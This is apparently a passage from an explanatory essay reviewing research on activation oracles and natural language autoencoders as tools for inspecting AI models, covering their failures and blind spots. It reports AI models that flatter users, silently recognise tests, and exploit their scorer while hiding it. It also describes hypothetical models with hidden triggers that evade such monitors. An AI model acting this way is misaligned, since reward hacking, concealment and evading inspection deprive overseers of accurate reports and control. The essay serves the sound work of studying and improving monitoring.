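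The last main test used six models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, and a second AI system used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed. The second system scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with an earlier method that needed separate tuning for each model. To score 2, it had to identify the subject of the bad advice, and to score higher, it had to notice that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so it isn't clear that a higher score was possible.

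Asking a model directly sometimes works far better than reading its activations. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods and sports. Oracles then answered questions about these people from activations recorded while a model processed only a person's name. They were right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. But an inspector can't rely on direct questions if the model might lie.

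### Activations or nearby text?

A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle found it in the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describe two other possible sources. Since most of the oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, it may reconstruct the text around the recorded tokens and answer from that, which they call *text inversion*. It may also answer from its own general knowledge. In their tests on politically sensitive topics that Chinese models lie about, an oracle given no activations did as well as one given them, or better.

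They therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby text would not help:

- **Predicting a number.** A model received an arithmetic problem and had to answer without written reasoning. Just before it did, the oracle had to say what number was coming. It kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.
- **Detecting flattery.** The researchers chose questions on which a model changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell these cases from ordinary ones. They measured this by the chance that a random flattering case gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, known as the *AUC*. Guessing gives 0.5, and the oracle reached 0.60 at best.
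- **Noticing missing information.** A model worked on either a complete puzzle or one that lacked a necessary fact. At some point the researchers made the text identical in both cases, although the model's earlier input differed. The oracle's verdict on whether anything was missing was the same in 53 of 54 pairs, and it almost never identified the missing fact.

These tests are small and cover only one family of oracles. The flattery task had only ten cases of each kind. Jakkli and colleagues also point out that in the number task, the right number may have been high on the oracle's list of possible answers. Still, the number task is close to the situation that worries AISI, where a model works something out and leaves no written trace.

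The answers were often of little use even when the text could help. Of the oracle's responses to 77 sets of activations from varied problems, 49.4% were too generic to be informative, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations." Others were specific but wrong, such as the answer that a model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid when it was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan.

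The oracles did better at some tasks. When asked to choose among four possible reasons for a model's change of direction, one oracle was right on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text of the same tokens. Oracles could also detect a slight artificial push towards the concept of a pirate before it visibly affected the model's writing. Fine-tuning a model to have a secret may affect its activations similarly, which could explain why the original tests went so well.

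A later conference abstract, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that researchers always repeat a test without activations. If the score stays the same, the oracle wasn't using them.

### Repairing the oracle

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, set out to fix these problems. Their co-authors include both Karvonen and Nanda. They made four changes to the training:

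- They replaced the questions about instructions. In the new set, a language model splits another model's chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations.
- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- For the missing-words task, they used text that the model itself had written instead of web pages.
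- They doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

On their collection of tests, where 0 corresponds to guessing, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. A score for avoiding invented claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. A score for giving specific answers, again with 0 for guessing, rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so the answers were still often vague. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal but find the new oracle much easier to use.

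They also dispute part of the earlier criticism. On a flattery task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time because it usually answered "no". But it gave "yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user, with an AUC of 0.83. The oracle's tendency to answer "no" can't fully explain the earlier result if Jakkli and colleagues also used these probabilities to calculate their figure of 0.60. Either way, an inspector who reads only the written answer would miss the information in the probabilities.

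Asking the oracle repeatedly helps filter out invented answers. In the Taboo game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time when the oracle received activations from one token. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers and kept a word only if at least eight of them gave it. A word met this threshold in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those words were correct.

A *linear probe* is a simpler tool that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to answer one particular question, such as whether the model is flattering the user. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks of this kind matched linear probes but never clearly did better. The oracle's advantage is that an inspector can ask it a new question without training a new probe. In one early experiment, a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations also did about as well as the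 oracle, though Bauer and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would add little to a monitor that can already read the clerk's text.

### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles got worse when their training used activations from the model under suspicion. They trained models to play Taboo with five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on each model's activations. The table gives the results for models that had been trained only on the game and were willing to give hints.

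| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| the original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle was worse at naming its own word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Linear probes could still find the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information did reach the oracle, but its later layers failed to turn it into an answer. Undoing the fine-tuning in some of the middle layers made the right word more probable again.

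In August 2026 Raffaello Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reported a similar problem with habits. They used small models that had learned either to favour Italian food or to keep bringing up military submarines. An oracle built from a model with one of these habits often missed the same habit in other models, even those that had acquired it through a different kind of training, but it could still detect the other habit.

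An activation has one part that depends on the current text and another that is present whatever the text is. They speculate that the oracle learns to ignore the constant part because the correct answers in training depend only on the text. If the model behind the oracle always has Italian food somewhere in its activations, Italian food belongs to the constant part, so the oracle would learn to ignore it.

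An office would have this problem if it built both its clerk and its oracle from a model that already tended to delete files. It could avoid the problem by building the oracle from an earlier version without the tendency, but such a version may not exist, because some behaviours emerge during a model's first training on large amounts of text, or gradually over several later stages. The experiments tested the worst case, in which the oracle's starting model had the full habit, and nobody yet knows how much a weak tendency would matter.

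### Explanations without a question

An activation oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that needs no question. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activation close to the original.

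They measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*,

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. The two models first learn from summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A text can score well without being true or even readable, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and reordering their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

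Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The method's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, a cause they had not thought to look for. Someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An inspector with an activation oracle would have needed to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian, and that question might have prompted the oracle to answer yes.

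Researchers using the autoencoder also found signs that Claude recognised tests without mentioning it. These signs appeared in more than 5% of the transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, but the signs became less frequent or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the signs were genuine.

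In a harder trial, an AI investigator had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. With the autoencoder, the investigator could identify this motive even without access to the model's training data. The researchers had built the autoencoder from the misaligned model, so an autoencoder doesn't always miss the problems of the model it came from.

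Autoencoders also make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. An explanation may correctly identify the subject as Korean history but name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur over several tokens. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

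### Answers about a single run

An activation oracle receives activations from only one run on one request, whereas a halting oracle that clears a clerk has covered every request and every step. A clerk that deletes files only when a request contains a certain code word may seem harmless on every other request. When Fornasiere and colleagues recorded activations from Taboo models answering prompts unrelated to the game, none of their oracles could name any of the secret words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put a planted trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it.

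The answer also comes without a certificate, so the inspector cannot confirm a report that the clerk has no plan to delete a file. With an autoencoder, the inspector can partly test an explanation by editing it, turning it back into an activation and inserting that into the model. In one case, an explanation suggested that Claude was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, and Claude's line then often ended in "mouse" or "house". But such edits worked only about half the time, and a failed edit doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong.

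An unproved answer could still be useful if the inspector knew how often such answers were wrong. Researchers can measure this for models in which they planted the secrets. Karvonen and colleagues caution that these models differ from the originals in one narrow respect, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways. For a new kind of clerk, nobody has a list of true answers to check against, and a supplier might have chosen that clerk because the oracle gives wrong answers about it. An office therefore can't judge from the 94.3% accuracy for secret words how far to trust the answer "This clerk has no plan to delete anything."
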